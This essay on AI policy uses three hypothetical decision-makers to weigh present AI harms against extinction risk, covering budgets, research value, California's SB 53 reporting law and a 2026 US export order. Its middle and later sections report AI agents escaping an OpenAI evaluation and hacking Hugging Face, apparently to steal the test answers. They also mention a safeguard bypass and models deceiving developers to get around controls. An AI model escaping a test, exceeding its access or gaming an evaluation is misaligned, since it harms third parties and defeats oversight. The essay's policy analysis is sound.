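Consider three hypothetical people who each control a charitable budget and vote in a state legislature. All three put present harms first, but for different reasons. Paula thinks extinction from AI is unlikely and puts its probability at 0.5%, close to the superforecasters' median. Eric thinks the probability is unknown and refuses to use any figure. Joan's reason is justice, because she thinks the people AI has already harmed have the stronger claim to help.

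### Splitting the budget

If programme B removes one part in 100,000 of the risk, the break-even probability is about 1.2%, and all three would favour programme A.

Paula expects B to prevent 410 deaths and A to prevent 1,000. If every dollar within each programme does equal good, she has no reason to split the money. She should split it if B's first dollars do much more good than its last. For example, if a tenth of the budget achieved half of B's benefit, it would prevent 205 deaths in B but only 100 in A, so she should give B a tenth and A the rest.

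Even if someone showed that B removed a hundred times as much of the risk, Eric would stay with A and give B nothing, while Paula would switch to B.

Joan would also stay with A, but she would probably have it pay for legal aid before audits, because legal aid reaches people whom AI has already harmed. She would try to make whichever police force or benefits agency was responsible pay the bill.

### Paying for research

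Research is worth something to Paula only if it might change her choice. Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance that a thorough study would lead her to an estimate of 0.1%, and a 10% chance that it would lead her to 4.1%. These average out at her present 0.5%. At 4.1%, B would prevent about 3,360 deaths. If she could see the result before choosing, she would pick A nine times in ten and B otherwise:

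0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 3,360 = 1,236 deaths prevented

That is 236 more than she can expect without the study, so the study would be worth up to 19% of her budget (again assuming every dollar does equal good). Real studies settle much less, as the 2023 exercise with sceptics and worried experts suggests, so Paula should spend far less than 19%, though probably more than nothing.

If extinction risk deserves no weight, learning about it has no value either. To justify paying for research, Eric has to read his rule as "no weight until somebody can estimate the risk". Narayanan and Kapoor seem to take this milder view. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they make reducing uncertainty a policy goal and ask for more research funding. They complain that little is known about how attackers actually use AI, and that the AI Incident Database covers only what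 journalists notice because it relies on news reports. Eric would rather fund work on these gaps than another survey of probabilities.

Joan may object to paying forecasters while victims can't afford lawyers, but she has a strong reason to fund research that finds victims nobody has counted yet.

### Requiring companies to report incidents

California's Senate Bill 53 (2025) requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Fines can reach $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review.

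The law's first big test came in the summer of 2026, when AI agents escaped from an internal OpenAI evaluation and hacked Hugging Face. The San Francisco news site Mission Local (2026) reports that about 700 agents joined the attack, apparently to steal the answers to the evaluation. A state official told a hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why. Three of the law's four kinds of incident require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

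Paula would vote for SB 53 and then try to widen it. She needs to hear about near misses, because a report made after many people have died comes too late to prevent those deaths. Arnold and Llerena suggest basing the reporting duty on what would most change the public's understanding of the risk, including unexpected abilities and security failures that hurt nobody.

Eric can support reporting without any view about extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor list it among "no regret" policies, which help however AI develops. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a response to a dilemma, since acting early may entrench bad rules and waiting may leave people exposed. Eric would mainly object to the secrecy, because a government can't justify restrictions to citizens with evidence they never see. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and officials will publish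 only anonymised, aggregated information, once a year from 2027.

For Joan, SB 53 does very little. A wrongly refused benefit or a false face match is not a critical safety incident, however badly it affects the victim. She might vote for the law because it costs little, but she would work harder for measures like the laws protecting workers from AI that Governor Newsom signed in September 2026 (ABC News, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks*, 2026).

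### Restricting a powerful model

A US government order of 12 June 2026 suspended access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for foreigners "whether inside or outside the United States". Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic turned both models off for all customers to be sure of complying. The government lifted the order on 30 June after a Commerce Department review, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

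Officials cited national security rather than extinction, but the case is still useful because the government cut off access to a powerful model over a danger it had not publicly shown to exist.

Paula would weigh what the order achieved against what customers lost in those 18 days. She might support a short pause while officials investigated, and then support lifting it once they were satisfied. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, similarly recommends policymaking that can "scale proportionately to evolving threats".

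Eric would oppose the order. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, written before it, Narayanan and Kapoor give three signs that an intervention needs an unusually strong justification:

- It restricts people because of harm the government expects, without showing that the harm has happened.
- It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm.
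- The executive acts alone, outside the normal process of making law.

The June order seems to fit all three. According to Malay Mail's *US bans foreign access to Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), the government gave no specific details about its concern, though Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Publishing the method could have helped attackers, so some secrecy was reasonable. But officials could have shown the evidence privately to a court or a congressional committee.

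Eric could accept voluntary testing before release, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider a much milder step because it may give defenders time to prepare. He would want the rules to be public. The administration reportedly finalised a voluntary framework in August but declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework is voluntary in name only.

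Joan objects to companies imposing serious risks on people who haven't agreed to them. OpenAI's test had already done something like this on a small scale, since Hugging Face got hacked despite having no part in the test. That gives her a reason to support restricting models that could do much worse. But the June order sorted people by nationality. Under it, a foreign student in California would lose access while her American classmate kept it, though neither had done anything wrong. Joan would prefer a rule about how the company behaves.

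### When the facts change

| New fact | Who should change course | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Credible estimates of the risk rise from 0.5% to 2.5% | Paula | B would now prevent about 2,050 deaths in expectation, twice as many as A. |
| Researchers validate a method of estimating the risk | Eric | He can no longer leave extinction out of the decision, although a low enough result would still favour A. |
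| A police force proves that it has stopped its wrongful arrests and compensated the victims | Joan | Those victims have received what the police owed them, so she should help people who are still waiting. |

A fivefold rise is large but not far-fetched, because the forecasts of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel depended heavily on the speed of AI progress.

A single incident can also raise Paula's estimate. Fortune's *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing company Apollo Research, calling the Hugging Face hack "a wake-up call to take loss of control seriously". Suppose Paula thinks such a hack would be three times as likely if the better estimate were 4.1% rather than 0.1%. Her confidence in the higher figure should then rise from 10% to 25%, and her overall estimate to 1.1%, just short of the break-even point.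 If she thinks it would be four times as likely, her overall estimate becomes 1.3% and she should switch to B.

It is hard to choose between three and four. The choice depends largely on how well OpenAI had secured the test, and the outside investigators agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how effective its safeguards were.

Governor Newsom has changed course roughly as Paula should. In 2024 he vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. In September 2026, amid alarm about rogue AI, he told state agencies to draft safety rules that included this "kill switch", as Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. In November the state released its next steps on mandatory safety standards, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*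 (2026).

Eric would not estimate a probability from the hack, but he could still require companies to secure their tests, because weak test security has now caused real damage. Joan would not move her grants if she gives victims absolute priority, but her vote might change, because a higher risk strengthens her objection to companies that endanger people without asking them.

Eric would consider a method validated only if it accurately predicted related events, such as AI systems escaping from tests, and gave reasons that other people could check. Narayanan and Kapoor accept in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that forecasts might one day be good enough, "though we aren't holding our breath". Even a sound method might not settle the budget. If it gave a range of 0.5% to 2%, the break-even point would fall inside that range, so Eric would still need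 a rule for choosing under uncertainty. Paula should also switch if the method gave a figure above 1.2%.

Joan's case depends on why she thought the victims came first. If it was because the police owed them a debt, payment settles it. If it was because they were badly off, a man who is still poor after being compensated still has a claim. Either way, her next grant would probably go to other victims, not B. Paula, however, might switch to B, because once A's best projects are finished, the rest may prevent fewer than the 410 deaths she expects B to prevent.

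### Holding two reasons at once

A second reason adds support if it would still favour present harms when the first no longer did. Suppose Paula also believes that benefits to badly-off people count three times as much, and that a tenth of humanity are as badly off as the people A helps. Applying this weight to badly-off people on both sides of the comparison raises the break-even probability from 1.2% to about 3%. If her estimate rises to 2.5%, she can keep funding A.

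Above 3%, she should switch to B. Her two beliefs still don't conflict, because the extra weight is part of the same calculation. They would conflict if she gave A's clients absolute priority. Expected value would then favour B at any estimate above 1.2%, while her principle of justice would still require A, and she would have to choose between them.

Paula's and Eric's reasons both favour A if the risk is unknown but certainly below 1.2%. They may conflict after an incident like the Hugging Face hack, because Paula would then have to estimate the risk again, which Eric's method doesn't allow.

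Eric's and Joan's reasons are compatible on budgets, since investigators can establish the harms Joan cares about. But they can conflict over how to regulate those harms. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that labelling a whole field such as hiring or benefits "high-risk" may be a mistake, because the label covers harmless tasks like reading scanned text as well as decisions that can ruin someone's life. Joan may still want the broad label if narrower rules would let some employers and agencies avoid regulation. A rule covering every automated decision about a person might satisfy both Eric and Joan.

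Eric's and Joan's reasons conflict more deeply over releasing powerful models. When nobody knows how dangerous a model is, Eric's reason requires the government to justify stopping the release, and Joan's may require the company to justify going ahead. Making companies pay for the harm they cause avoids some of this conflict, because a court can award damages without predicting the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor think liability suits AI better than rules based on predicted risk, though they warn that it can be hard to prove what caused a harm and that the threat of lawsuits may discourage useful work. Liability could compensate a company like Hugging Face, but it can't compensate anyone for extinction, so a person who accepts both reasons still has to decide whether the government or the company bears the burden of proof.
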